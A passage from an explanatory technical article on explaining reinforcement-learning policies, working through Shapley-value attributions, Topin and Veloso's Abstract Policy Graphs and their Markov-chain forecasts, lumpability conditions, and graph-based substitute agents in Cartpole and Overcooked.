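They then average the Shapley values over the states the agent visits. In the five-square grid, the averages are 1.43 for the horizontal coordinate and 0.64 for the vertical one. They suggest that similar averages for a self-driving car could be used to find which parts of the road system are most worth improving.

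The two ways of hiding a feature give very different results for item 3 in the production task.

| Shapley value of item 3 | State 0000 | State 0010 |
|---|---|---|
| for the probability of a4 | −0.03 | 0.01 |
| for the return, hiding items in this state only | −0.25 | 0.08 |
| for the return, hiding items in every state | 3.21 | 0.71 |

If we hide item 3 from the agent only in state 0000, it still sees that item 4 is missing and makes it, so its expected return stays at −3. If we hide item 3 in every state, the agent cannot tell 0001 from 0011, so in both it takes a3 a third of the time and a1 two thirds of the time. On average this wastes two steps in 0001 and half a step in 0011, and the expected return from 0000 falls to −5.5.

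Hiding a feature everywhere therefore shows that item 3 matters, which both kinds of single-state explanation miss. But the result is one number for the whole remaining run, so someone who sees 3.21 can tell that item 3 matters a lot after 0000, but not that it matters in 0001 and 0011, or what the agent does in those states.

### Averaging over many states

We can use feature attribution to explain many decisions and combine the results, but simply averaging them fails. Beechey and colleagues prove that a feature's contribution to the probability of an action always averages to zero over all states when each state is weighted by how often the agent visits it.

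The reason is that Shapley values measure how far the action's probability in one state is from its average probability. For any set of known features C, the average of π̃(C) over the visited states is simply the overall probability of the action. Adding feature i to the set does not change that average, so every difference π̃(C ∪ {i}) − π̃(C) in the Shapley formula averages out to zero. The production task shows the cancellation for a4:

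| States | Share of steps | Contribution of item 4 | Contribution of item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0000, 0100 | 10% | 0.633 | −0.033 |
| 0001, 0101 | 20% | −0.367 | −0.033 |
| 0010, 0110 | 30% | 0.586 | 0.014 |
| 0011, 0111 | 40% | −0.414 | 0.014 |
| Weighted average | | 0 | 0 |

Item 4 determines in every state whether the agent takes a4, but its average contribution equals that of an item that never does. The same proof applies to contributions to the predicted return. Contributions to performance don't have to cancel out, but Beechey and colleagues leave open whether averaging them is useful. They also suggest averaging over other sets of states, such as particularly important ones.

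One simple fix is to average the absolute values. For a4, this gives 0.48 for item 4 and 0.02 for item 3, a sensible ranking. Doing the same for a1 and a3 would show that item 3 matters to those choices, while item 2 gets zero throughout. So averages can show which features the policy depends on across its states.

The averages can't recover the order of events. They depend on how often the agent visits each state, so shuffling the record of visited states would leave every average the same. The table above doesn't show that the agent goes from 0001 to 0010, or that it makes item 4 twice.

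Explaining many states also takes a lot of computation. Beechey and colleagues treat a 4×4 game of Minesweeper, with 16 features and about 175,000 states, as close to the limit for calculating Shapley values exactly. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* trains a neural network to estimate the values for all states at once, using states that the agent meets as it follows its policy. The network can keep learning as the policy changes, whereas sampling would have to start again.

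### Testing a hypothesis from one state

Another reply is to treat an explanation of one state as only a hypothesis about the policy, and then test it. Beechey and colleagues give an example from Minesweeper. In one position, two unopened squares that hid mines had negative contributions to performance. They suspected that seeing a square unopened made the agent more likely to open it, and the contributions to the action probabilities supported this. In the previous position, seeing one of these squares unopened also made the agent more likely to open it, but its contribution to performance was not negative, because it increased the probability of the best move much more. However, their check compared two sets of attributions and did not change anything in the game.

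In the production task, it is easy to test directly whether an explanation of one decision generalizes. After seeing the agent's decision in state 0010, someone might guess that it makes item 4 whenever it doesn't have one. They can then run the policy on the other three non-terminal states without item 4. It returns a4 each time, which confirms the guess as a rule that covers half of the policy.

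This kind of test still checks only the next action. To learn about the order of events, the tester has to change the state and let the agent run. For example, removing item 3 from state 0010 changes the sequence from a4, a1 to a4, a3, a4, a1. Atrey and colleagues did something similar when they changed the score in Amidar and let the agent play on, but they summarised each game by its reward, which does not show the order of actions.

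Running the agent shows what happens from one starting state, and the tester has to choose which change to try. The explanation of a4 helps little with that choice, because it gives no reason to suspect item 3.

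## How is a policy turned into a Markov chain of abstract states?

We can see item 3's role in the production task only by following the agent from state to state. A Markov chain records these moves as a set of states with fixed transition probabilities, where the next state depends only on the present one. In an Abstract Policy Graph (APG), each node of the chain is a group of states in which the agent takes the same action, and each arrow has a transition probability. Topin and Veloso build these graphs with an algorithm called APG Gen.

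### The chain that a policy already induces

A deterministic policy fixes the action in every state, so the next state depends on the current state alone:

P_π(s′ | s) = P(s′ | s, π(s))

A fixed policy therefore reduces a Markov decision process to a Markov chain, as Castro (2019), in *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, points out. This step involves no approximation. In the production task, the chain consists of two separate runs:

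- 0000 → 0001 → 0010 → 0011 → end
- 0100 → 0101 → 0110 → 0111 → end

With these two lines and the action for each state, anyone can predict everything the agent will do. But the chain has a node for every state. A task with 15 items has 16,384 non-terminal states, and one with 30 items has more than 536 million. A chain that large is unreadable, so Topin and Veloso merge the original states, which they call grounded states, into abstract states. Saulières counts nine works that use a graph as a substitute for a policy, and five of them, including Topin and Veloso's, compute abstract states.

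Researchers had merged states before, mostly to give an agent a smaller problem to learn. The agent still has to choose its actions, so two states can share a group only if they are alike under every action. Castro describes a strict version of this requirement, called bisimulation. For every action, the two states must give the same reward and have the same probability of leading into each group.

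By that standard, no two of the eight states in the production task can share a group. Action a2 succeeds in 0011 and fails in 0111, so these two states differ. States 0010 and 0110 then differ because a4 leads from them to 0011 and 0111, and 0000 and 0100 differ by the same reasoning. But the agent never takes a2, and Castro's on-policy version of bisimulation compares only what happens under the policy, so it allows four groups of two states each. An APG describes a single policy, so it can ignore differences that would matter only if the agent acted differently.

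### What makes two states similar

Ideally, two states would share a group if the agent would take each action with about the same probability at every future time step, whichever state it started from. In a deterministic task, this means the same sequence of actions follows from both. Topin and Veloso give this condition but don't test it directly, because that would require an expectation over all future states, which often takes a lot of computation and depends on knowing the transitions for every state.

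APG Gen compares the states' values instead. V(s) already contains an expectation over everything that happens after s, it depends on the policy, and a trained agent usually comes with an estimate of it. The reasoning is that states with similar values lead to similar rewards, so the agent probably treats them similarly. APG Gen would also work with another measure.

Castro proves that the difference between two states' values under a policy is at most their distance under the on-policy measure, so states at distance zero have equal values. States with equal values can still be far apart. In one of Castro's examples, two states have the same optimal value but different optimal actions.

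APG Gen would keep those two states apart, because it never groups states with different actions, but it can still miss differences in later actions. Suppose a delivery robot leaves the depot through the same door with every parcel, then turns left or right depending on the label. If both addresses are equally far away and earn the same reward, V is the same for both labels. The algorithm then puts both kinds of parcel in one group, however strict its threshold, and the chain has a random branch after the door even though the label determines the direction. The algorithm may also split states that lead to the same actions if their values differ, for example because one parcel earns a higher reward.

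A measure based on actions would avoid both errors. *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines such a measure, in which two states are close if the optimal policies are similar in those states and in the states that follow. The measure is meant to help agents generalise to new environments, not to explain the agents, but it is closer to Topin and Veloso's ideal condition than V is.

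### Sorting the transitions by action

APG Gen needs the policy, the value function and a list of observed transitions. Each transition records the state, the action, the next state, the reward and whether the episode ended. The algorithm can query the policy and the value function without access to the network's weights, so the training method doesn't matter.

The transitions can come from the agent's training, but the policy changes during training, so old records contain actions that the finished agent would no longer take. For example, an early version of the agent may have tried a2 in state 0011. APG Gen checks which action the current policy takes in each recorded state and discards the transition if the recorded action is different. If all the transitions from a state are discarded, that state drops out of the data.

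The algorithm then sorts the remaining transitions into one group for each action. In the production task, this gives a group of four states for a4 and groups of two for a3 and a1. The sorting works only for deterministic policies, which are the only kind Topin and Veloso consider.

From here on, the algorithm splits groups by their states' features, each of which must have only two possible values. The items in the production task already have this form. For other tasks, someone has to convert the features first, for example by replacing a colour with a yes-or-no feature for each possible colour, or a speed with several features that each record whether it is below a certain limit. The agent's own network still receives the original state. The choice of limits matters because the algorithm can't separate two speeds that have the same values for all of these features. In a survey co-written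 with Topin and Veloso, Milani and colleagues mention this conversion as an assumption that future methods might relax.

### Measuring importance within a group

APG Gen checks whether a group still mixes different kinds of state by measuring how strongly each feature is related to V within the group. It uses FIRM, which *The Feature Importance Ranking Measure* (Zien, Krämer and colleagues, 2009) proposed as a way to interpret any trained model that outputs a number.

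FIRM first calculates the average output for each value of a feature. If these averages are all the same, the feature has no importance. Otherwise, its importance is their standard deviation, with each value weighted by how often it occurs. For a feature f with the values 0 and 1 in a group c, this gives

I_f(c) = (q₀ − q₁) √(p₀p₁)

Here q₀ and q₁ are the average V of the group's states where f is 0 and where f is 1, and p₀ and p₁ are the shares of the group's states with each value of f. The formula follows from the definition of the standard deviation. The group's overall average differs from q₀ by p₁(q₀ − q₁) and from q₁ by p₀(q₀ − q₁), so the variance is p₀p₁(q₀ − q₁)². A negative result means that V is higher on average when f is 1. APG Gen uses only the absolute value.

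A feature that has the same value throughout a group has an importance of zero, because p₀ or p₁ is then zero. The square root reaches its maximum of ½ when the two values are equally common, so a feature's importance is at most half the difference between the two averages.

Zien and colleagues designed FIRM to account for correlations, so a feature the model never uses can get a high score because it tends to occur together with one that matters. They consider this an advantage, since it can uncover related features. In an APG, however, it means the algorithm may split a group on a feature the agent ignores. Shapley values that respect correlations have the same problem.

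### Splitting until no feature is important

APG Gen finds the feature with the greatest importance in any group and splits that group in two by that feature's value. It then recalculates the importance of every feature in both halves and repeats until no feature in any group has an importance greater than a threshold, ε. The process has to end because a feature is constant within each half after a split, so it can't split either half again.

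In their experiments, Topin and Veloso set ε to the smallest difference between the Q-values of the best and second-best actions. In PrereqWorld this is 1, the value lost by wasting a step. They interpret a feature's importance as the expected change in V when the feature switches from 0 to 1. Under this interpretation, once the splitting stops, changing one feature should not change V by more than the value lost through the smallest possible mistake.

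But the square root makes the threshold looser than this. When both values of a feature are equally common, a difference of 2 in the averages gives an importance of 1. When one value occurs in only 10% of the states, the difference must exceed 3.3 for the importance to exceed 1.

Topin and Veloso also argue that if no feature is important in a group of states, the agent treats all the states in that group the same way. This is not true when two features matter only in combination. Suppose V is −1 if the agent has both of two parts or neither, and −3 if it has only one. If all four cases are equally common, the average V is −2 whether or not the agent has a given part. Both features then have zero importance, so the algorithm doesn't split the group, even though V differs by 2 between some of its states.

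### Counting the transitions between groups

Once the groups are final, each becomes an abstract state. A lookup table maps each grounded state to its abstract state, and the algorithm uses it to find where every transition leads. The probability of moving from one abstract state to another is the share of the first one's transitions that end in the second. For example, if 50 of an abstract state's 200 transitions lead to another abstract state, the probability of that move is ¼.

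Transitions that finish the task lead to an abstract state for termination. Its only arrow leads back to itself with probability 1, because the probabilities out of every node of a Markov chain must add up to 1.

The probability on an arrow is an average over all transitions from the group, so individual states in the group can have different probabilities. Predictions over several steps also rely on the assumption that the next abstract state depends only on the current one, which can make them less accurate.

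### Two chains for the production task

Topin and Veloso do not publish a graph for the task with four items, so the following calculation applies their algorithm by hand to the eight non-terminal states. It uses one transition from each state so that all the states have equal weight.

The groups for a3 and a1 need no further splits. V is −2 in both states of the a3 group and 0 in both states of the a1 group, so no feature has any importance there. The a4 group contains 0000 and 0100, where V is −3, and 0010 and 0110, where V is −1. Items 1 and 4 are absent from all four states and have zero importance. Item 2 also has zero importance, because the average V is −2 with and without it. For item 3, the average is −3 without it and −1 with it, so

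I₃ = (−3 − (−1)) × √(½ × ½) = −1

The size of the importance is 1. With ε = 1, the algorithm does not split the group, because it requires an importance greater than the threshold. The result is a coarse chain with three abstract states and the terminal state:

| Abstract state | Grounded states | Action | Leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| no item 4 | 0000, 0010, 0100, 0110 | a4 | "4 but not 3" (½), "3 and 4" (½) |
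| 4 but not 3 | 0001, 0101 | a3 | "no item 4" (1) |
| 3 and 4 | 0011, 0111 | a1 | end (1) |

With a slightly lower threshold, ε = 0.9, the algorithm splits the a4 group on item 3. Nothing else changes, because V is then constant within every group. The result is a fine chain with four abstract states:

| Abstract state | Grounded states | Action | Leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither 3 nor 4 | 0000, 0100 | a4 | "4 but not 3" (1) |
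| 4 but not 3 | 0001, 0101 | a3 | "3 but not 4" (1) |
| 3 but not 4 | 0010, 0110 | a4 | "3 and 4" (1) |
| 3 and 4 | 0011, 0111 | a1 | end (1) |

The fine chain shows that the agent makes item 4 twice and why. It also shows that item 2 makes no difference, since each group contains one state with item 2 and one without. Castro's on-policy bisimulation allows the same four groups.

The three groups in the coarse chain are the three outcomes of the decision tree from the first section. The chain adds the transitions between them but loses detail about what happens after a4. The task has no randomness, and the two probabilities of ½ appear only because the a4 group mixes states with and without item 3. From 0000, the agent always goes on to make item 3, and from 0010 it always makes item 1.

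The rule for setting ε therefore gives the less informative chain here, but only because of a tie. The result also depends on how often each state appears in the data, even when the policy is the same. Suppose the transitions come from complete runs with random starting states, and the algorithm counts repeated visits. Three quarters of the a4 transitions then start from states with item 3, because the agent passes through those states more often. The importance of item 3 falls to 2 × √(¼ × ¾), or about 0.87, so the algorithm does not split the group even with ε = 0.9. The probabilities on the group's two arrows also change, to ¼ for "4 but not 3" and ¾ for "3 and 4".

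### How long the algorithm takes

Topin and Veloso prove that the running time of APG Gen is at most proportional to |F|² |samples|, where |F| is the number of features and |samples| is the number of transitions.

The algorithm calculates the importance of all the features in a group in one pass. For each transition, it looks up V once and updates a count and a sum for each feature that has the value 0. It then calculates q₁ and p₁ from these numbers and the group's overall average, so it doesn't need separate sums for the value 1. The work for each transition is therefore proportional to |F|.

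Each split also removes one feature from further consideration in both halves, so a transition can take part in at most about |F| of these passes before all the features in its group are constant. Multiplying the number of passes by the work per pass gives |F|² for each transition. Sorting by action, building the lookup table and counting the arrows take less time.

The algorithm has to read each transition at least once, so its running time grows at least as fast as the number of transitions. That number can itself be a problem, because if the data have to cover a fixed share of the states, each new yes-or-no feature doubles the number needed.

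### Explaining a single decision from the chain

An APG can also explain individual decisions. The algorithm records the features it used to form each abstract state. A grounded state in the data belongs to an abstract state if and only if the policy takes the same action there and all the recorded features have the required values. Topin and Veloso call these features relevant. Changing one of them would put the grounded state in a different abstract state, while changing any other feature would not affect how the agent is supposed to treat it.

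In the fine chain, the record for state 0010 contains only item 3, whereas the explanations of a single action found that only item 4 affects the choice of a4. The algorithm never splits on item 4 because it first sorts the states by action, which already separates those that lack item 4 from those that have it. Item 3 is in the record because it determines what happens after a4. A reader can recover both reasons by listing the values that all the states in a group share. For the group containing 0010, the list is "has item 3, lacks items 1 and 4", and an arrow leads to the group where the agent makes item 1.

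In a task with eight items, Topin and Veloso describe one abstract state as all the states in which the agent has items 2 and 3. The agent makes item 1 in these states. Items 2 and 3 are the ingredients of item 1, so someone who knows the production rules can check that the agent behaves as it should.

They tested how well such explanations generalise on tasks with 15 items. They gave APG Gen only some of the non-terminal states, with one transition from each, and used the resulting groups to classify each feature of a state as important or not. They then compared these classifications with the correct ones, which they computed separately for each task. Each measurement used 100 tasks and 1,000 states per task. With 10% of the states, over 93% of the classifications were correct. With 80%, 98.7% were correct, both in tasks where ingredients always disappear and in tasks where they sometimes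 remain.

These percentages measure accuracy per feature, not per explanation. Each state has 15 features, so 93% accuracy means about one error per state, and 98.7% means about one error in every five states. The percentages also count features that the algorithm correctly labels unimportant, so if most features are unimportant in most states, a method that labeled every feature unimportant would also score well.

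Topin and Veloso suspect that the errors come from the order of the splits, because the algorithm always splits on the most important feature first and never merges the resulting groups. Suppose, for example, that V is −1 if the agent has both of two parts, A and B, and −3 otherwise. With a low threshold, the algorithm may split on A first and then split the states that have A on B. For a state with A but without B, the record lists both parts as relevant, although losing A would not change V.

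The test also leaves out errors in estimating the value function V, which would arise with most real agents. Topin and Veloso calculated the policies and value functions with value iteration, which updates the value of every state until the values stop changing. A neural network only estimates V, and its errors could produce splits unrelated to the agent's behaviour or hide splits that should be there.

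### How large the graph becomes

The graph is useful only if it has far fewer nodes than the original chain. Topin and Veloso generated tasks with 5 to 30 items, or 32 to 1,073,741,824 states, and found that the number of abstract states grew less than proportionally with the number of items. They infer that the graph's size depends more on the number of actions needed to finish the task than on the number of states.

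The experiment also used only tasks in which the agent needs on average about twice as many actions as there are items, give or take 10%, to keep the calculations manageable. It therefore shows that the graphs stay small when the number of states explodes but the solutions stay short. It didn't test environments where the solutions also become much longer or more varied.

Even in these tasks, a graph can't shrink indefinitely without losing information. If the task is deterministic and each node must determine all the remaining actions, two states can share a node only if they are the same number of steps from the end. The graph then needs at least one node for each step of the longest run, as in the fine chain, which has four nodes for a run of four actions. In Topin and Veloso's tasks, that minimum rises in proportion to the number of items. A graph that kept growing more slowly than the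 minimum would eventually have to merge states at different distances from the end, as the coarse chain does with 0000 and 0010.

A small graph can also require a lot of data. For each task, Topin and Veloso supplied half as many transitions as there were non-terminal states, which came to 8,192 for a task with 15 items and more than 268 million for one with 30.

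## What does the chain predict, and how far can it be trusted?

Every arrow in the fine chain for the production task has probability 1, so a reader can predict the agent's behaviour by following the arrows. When transitions are random, prediction takes some calculation. PrereqWorld has a parameter ρ, the probability that an ingredient remains after the agent uses it. If ρ is 0.2 instead of 0, the optimal policy stays the same, and we can keep the four abstract states of the fine chain, although APG Gen would need a threshold below 0.9 to find them. The only difference is that when the agent makes item 3, it keeps item 4 one time in five and can go straight to item 1.

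The transition matrix P lists the probabilities of all the arrows. The entry in row i and column j is the probability of moving from abstract state i to abstract state j in one step.

| From \ to | neither 3 nor 4 | 4 but not 3 | 3 but not 4 | 3 and 4 | end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither 3 nor 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 but not 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 but not 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
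| 3 and 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

### Several steps ahead

To find the probability of going from one state to another in two steps, we multiply the probabilities along each two-step path between them and add the results. Multiplying P by itself does this for all pairs of states at once. In general, as LibreTexts' *Absorbing Markov Chains* explains, the entry in row i and column j of Pⁿ is the probability that a chain starting in state i is in state j after n steps.

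The first rows of P, P², P³ and P⁴ give the forecast for an agent that starts in 0000:

| Steps taken | Abstract state | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | neither 3 nor 4 (1) | a4 |
| 1 | 4 but not 3 (1) | a3 |
| 2 | 3 but not 4 (0.8), 3 and 4 (0.2) | a4 (0.8), a1 (0.2) |
| 3 | 3 and 4 (0.8), end (0.2) | a1 (0.8), none (0.2) |
| 4 | end (1) | none |

Each abstract state has a single action, so a forecast of abstract states is also a forecast of actions. From 0000, the agent finishes after three actions with probability 0.2 and after four with probability 0.8.

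### Reaching a state and finishing the task

Some questions have no fixed number of steps, such as how long the task will take or whether the agent will ever have to remake item 4. The production task's chain is an absorbing Markov chain, which means that it has at least one state that the process can't leave and that every other state has a path to such a state. For these chains, Kemeny and Snell (1976), in *Finite Markov Chains*, derive the quantities of interest from a single "fundamental matrix". Let T be the part of P that covers moves between non-terminal states. The fundamental matrix is

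N = I + T + T² + T³ + … = (I − T)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. Each entry of Tᵏ is the probability of being in a particular state after k steps, so adding these probabilities over all k gives the expected number of visits to that state. For the fine chain with ρ = 0.2, N is

| Start \ visits to | neither 3 nor 4 | 4 but not 3 | 3 but not 4 | 3 and 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither 3 nor 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 3.8 |
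| 4 but not 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 2.8 |
| 3 but not 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 and 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The agent takes one action on each visit, so each row's total is the expected number of actions before the task ends. From 0000, it is 3.8. If the agent starts in one of the eight non-terminal states at random, it is the average of the four totals, 2.4.

The first row also shows that from 0000 the agent visits "3 but not 4" 0.8 times on average. Since it can visit this state at most once per run, 0.8 is also the probability that it will have to remake item 4. If the process can return to a state, the expected number of visits is larger than the probability of reaching it. To get the probability, we divide that number by the expected number of visits when the process starts in that state. In a LibreTexts example, a man walks randomly between three street corners until he reaches his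 home at one end or a bar at the other. Starting from the first corner, he visits the second once on average. Starting from the second, he is there twice on average, counting the start, so the probability that he ever gets from the first corner to the second is 1/2.

When a process can end in several ways, we can also find the probability of each ending by multiplying N by the matrix of one-step probabilities from the non-terminal states to the terminal ones. From the corner next to his home, the man ends up at home with probability 3/4 and in the bar with probability 1/4. For an agent, the two endings could be success and failure.

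V(0000) is now −2.8, from which we can recover the expected 3.8 actions, but not the split between runs of three and four actions.

### Loops and features that make no difference

Topin and Veloso suggest checking the chain for loops and for features that don't affect the agent's behaviour. The fine chain has no loops except the arrow from the terminal state to itself, so no run can take more than four actions. If it had another loop with no way out, an agent that entered it would get stuck. If the agent had a fixed positive probability of leaving the loop on each pass, it would eventually leave, but it might repeat the loop any number of times first.

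Each group in the fine chain has one state with item 2 and one without, and the arrows are correct for both. Item 2 therefore has no effect on any later action. A supervisor can use this kind of check when they know the agent should ignore some feature. But it's only reliable if the chain's groups are sound, because an algorithm can also leave a feature out by mistake.

### What the coarse chain gets wrong

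The coarse chain shows what happens when the groups are not sound. With ρ = 0 again, its abstract state "no item 4" leads with equal probability to "4 but not 3" and "3 and 4". From "4 but not 3" it always returns to "no item 4", and from "3 and 4" it always ends. If t is the expected number of actions from "no item 4", then

t = 1 + ½(1 + t) + ½ × 1

so t = 4. The actual number depends on which state the agent is in:

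| Actions from "no item 4" | Coarse chain | From 0000 | From 0010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | never | always |
| 4 | 1/4 | always | never |
| 6 or more | 1/4 | never | never |
| Expected number | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The prediction is correct for 0000 and twice the true number for 0010. It is also wrong on average over the group, since the true average is 3. The chain also gives a probability of 1/4 to runs of more than four actions, which never happen.

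The long runs come from the loop between "no item 4" and "4 but not 3". An agent that starts in 0000 goes round this loop once. When it returns to "no item 4", it holds item 3, so its next two actions are certain to be a4 and a1. But the chain doesn't record how the agent got there, so it again gives a probability of 1/2 that the agent has to make item 3, however many times this has already happened. Someone checking the graph for loops would find one that could repeat forever and might suspect a fault that the agent doesn't have.

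Bad groups can also hide a fault. Suppose an agent repeats a1 forever in state 0110, where it lacks item 4. Suppose also that its value estimates are wrong, so the algorithm groups 0110 with 0011 and 0111. With one transition from each state, the group's arrow to itself has probability 1/3 and its arrow to the end has probability 2/3. The chain predicts that the agent will certainly finish, after 1.5 actions on average, but from 0110 it never does.

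### When can states share a group without error?

Grouping the states of a Markov chain always produces a new process, in which we record only the current group. This process need not be a Markov chain. The original chain is lumpable with respect to a set of groups if the new process is a Markov chain from every starting distribution, with transition probabilities that don't depend on that distribution. Tian and Kannan (2006), in *Lumpability and Commutativity of Markov Processes*, quote Kemeny and Snell's condition for this. For every pair of groups E and F, the sum

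Σ p(s, s′) over all states s′ in F

must be the same for every state s in E. In other words, all the states in a group must have the same probability of moving into each group. The condition is both necessary and sufficient, and the shared probabilities are the transition probabilities of the new chain.

| Group | State | Probability of moving to each group | Same within the group? |
|---|---|---|---|
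| fine: neither 3 nor 4 | 0000 | "4 but not 3": 1 | |
| | 0100 | "4 but not 3": 1 | yes |
| fine: 3 but not 4 | 0010 | "3 and 4": 1 | |
| | 0110 | "3 and 4": 1 | yes |
| coarse: no item 4 | 0000, 0100 | "4 but not 3": 1 | |
| | 0010, 0110 | "3 and 4": 1 | no |

The other two groups, which are the same in both chains, also meet the condition, because both states in "3 and 4" move to the end and both states in "4 but not 3" move to the same group. The fine chain is therefore an exact summary, but the coarse chain isn't. The fine chain is still exact with ρ = 0.2, because 0001 and 0101 keep item 4 with the same probability.

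Tian and Kannan also give the condition as a matrix equation, which shows what APG Gen's averaging does. Let P now be the transition matrix of the original states. Let G be a matrix with one row per state and one column per group, with a 1 where the state belongs to the group and a 0 elsewhere. Let A be the matrix that averages over the states in each group with equal weights. The chain is lumpable if and only if

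G A P G = P G

PG contains each state's probabilities of moving to each group. Multiplying PG by A averages these probabilities within each group, and multiplying the result by G gives every state its group's average. The equation therefore holds only if averaging leaves PG unchanged. When APG Gen has one transition from each state of a deterministic task, its transition matrix is exactly the product A P G. In the coarse chain, the row of PG for 0000 has a 1 for "4 but not 3" and the row for 0010 has a 1 for "3 and 4", but averaging changes both rows to ½ for each of these two groups.

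APG Gen doesn't test for lumpability, so its groups may not be lumpable. Castro's on-policy bisimulation requires both lumpability and equal rewards, so its groups always are. Topin and Veloso's ideal condition is that states in a group lead to similar actions at every future time step. This doesn't guarantee lumpability because, as they point out, two states in a random environment can meet the condition and still have different probabilities of moving to other abstract states.

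Exact lumpability is hard to achieve in a large environment, but a chain that slightly violates it may still be useful. A developer can check how large the violation is. If some states in a group lead mostly to one abstract state and the others lead mostly to another, the average on the arrows describes neither set of states. Splitting the group would then improve the forecast but make the graph larger.

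### How accurate were the forecasts in PrereqWorld?

Topin and Veloso tested how much the Markov assumption matters in tasks with 15 items. They gave APG Gen transitions from half of the non-terminal states and used the resulting chain to predict the distribution of the agent's actions n steps ahead. They computed the true distributions separately and measured the share of actions for which the predicted and true distributions agreed. Each measurement used 100 randomly generated tasks and 1,000 runs per task.

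In deterministic tasks, the predictions were consistently correct. In two kinds of random task, with different values of ρ, accuracy declined steadily as n increased, with no sudden drop. Topin and Veloso attribute the decline to averaging transition probabilities over the states in a group and conclude that the Markov assumption is reasonable.

The result for deterministic tasks doesn't hold for all of them. The production task is deterministic, but with Topin and Veloso's own threshold of 1, its coarse chain predicts a3 and a1 with equal probability as the second action from 0000, although the agent always takes a3. In the experiment, such errors were rare in the larger tasks they generated. For random tasks, a supervisor should trust a forecast of the next few actions more than one of the twentieth action.

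The conditions were also favourable, since the value functions were again exact and every environment was a version of PrereqWorld, in which the features are already the items that matter. A forecast can also be accurate about actions but inaccurate about states, because several abstract states may share an action. For example, "neither 3 nor 4" and "3 but not 4" both have the action a4 in the fine chain, so a forecast that confuses them gets the current action right but the next one wrong.

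### Errors from the data

Even with perfect groups, the accuracy of the arrows depends on the transitions used to estimate them. With ρ = 0.2, the group "4 but not 3" contains the states 0001 and 0101. If APG Gen receives one transition from each, it can estimate the probability that item 4 survives only as 0, ½ or 1. Most likely, with probability 0.64, item 4 disappears both times. The chain then shows that the agent always has to remake item 4 and predicts four actions from 0000 instead of 3.8. With 100 transitions from this group, the estimate would typically be off by about 0.04.

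More data reduces this error but doesn't correct bad groups. It only makes the coarse chain's averages more precise, and those averages depend on which states the data came from. Using transitions from complete runs changes the probabilities on the arrows from "no item 4" to ¼ and ¾. The predicted number of actions from that group then falls from 4 to about 2.7, which is still wrong for both 0000 and 0010. But the average forecast for a random starting state improves from 3.5 actions, when all states are weighted equally, to the correct 2.5, because the data from complete runs weights states by how often the agent visits them.

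Topin and Veloso note that their one-step probabilities hold for the sampled states but not for arbitrary ones. A new state can be classified by the features that define each group, but nobody has observed where the agent goes from that state.

### Changed environments and hidden memory

Moving a policy to a new environment can change its Markov chain even if the policy stays the same. When ρ changes from 0 to 0.2, the agent still takes the same action in every state, but the expected number of actions from 0000 falls from 4 to 3.8. A chain made from the old data would still have the right actions on its nodes but the wrong probability on one arrow.

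Groups that worked well can also stop working when the environment changes. Suppose the production process changes so that item 4 no longer disappears if the agent holds item 2 while making item 3. With ρ = 0, the agent then needs three actions from 0100 and still needs four from 0000. The fine chain puts these two states in the same group, so adjusting its arrows can't correct it. It would need new groups that take item 2 into account.

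The chain also assumes that the agent's action depends only on the current state. Many agents have memory, such as the Atari agents of Greydanus and colleagues. Suppose a delivery robot alternates between turning left and turning right at the same junction. A chain without the robot's memory would give each turn a probability of ½, so it would predict two left turns in a row a quarter of the time, which never happens. Adding the last turn to the state solves the problem but doubles the number of states at the junction. The same error occurs when the environment depends on something the recorded features omit.

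### A substitute agent that acts from the graph

One way to test a graph is to use it as a policy. Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao (2021), in *Applying and Verifying an Explainability Method Based on Policy Graphs*, did this with Cartpole, a standard task in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. They used a policy graph, which records observed states and transitions, but unlike Topin and Veloso they grouped the states by hand. Following a method by Hayes and Shah, they described each state with statements such as "the pole is falling to the left" or "the cart is near the middle". They trained 105 agents for different lengths of time, let each play 2,000 runs, and recorded how often it took each action in each described state. A substitute agent then followed the graph by taking the most frequent action for the current description. A run counted as a success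 if the pole stayed up for 200 steps.

The first substitutes often dropped the pole or drove off the track. Climent and colleagues suspected that their ten original statements couldn't describe a pole that leans to one side but stays stable because the cart is moving. After they added two statements for this situation, the substitutes worked well. The test had revealed a gap in the descriptions that wasn't apparent from reading the explanations.

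They compared five ways of choosing actions:

| Who chooses each action | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| original agent | 78.65% |
| substitute | 78.16% |
| original or substitute, at random | 72.95% |
| original or a random action, at random | 5.54% |
| random actions only | 0% |

The mixed policy tests whether the substitute's actions are compatible with the original's. If the original agent had to correct bad actions half the time, it would mostly fail, as it does when random actions replace the substitute's. The small drop, from 78.65% to 72.95%, shows that the substitute's actions are mostly sensible.

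However, the substitute often chooses different actions from the original agent. Climent and colleagues ran all the policies from the same random starting situations and compared how much the cart moved on average. The correlation between the original agent and its substitute was only 0.26, and it was 0.55 for the pole's movement. They concluded that the graph roughly describes the agent's general behaviour but may not explain individual runs precisely. The nearly identical success rates also combine agents with different amounts of training. For agents with 10,000 to 40,000 training steps, the substitutes succeeded in more than 80% of runs and the originals in fewer.

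### Substitutes in a game for two players

Domènech i Vila and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Behaviour of Reinforcement Learning Agents in a Multi-Agent Cooperative Environment*, applied the test to Overcooked-AI, a game in which two agents prepare and deliver soup together. They described each state with ten features, such as what each agent is holding and where its partner is, which allow 37,324,800 possible states. They built the graphs from 1,500 episodes per kitchen layout. If each episode ran for 400 steps, as in training, a graph could include at most 1.6% of the possible states, though many of those states may never occur. When a substitute reached a state outside its graph, it used a known state that differed in only one feature, or acted at random if there was none.

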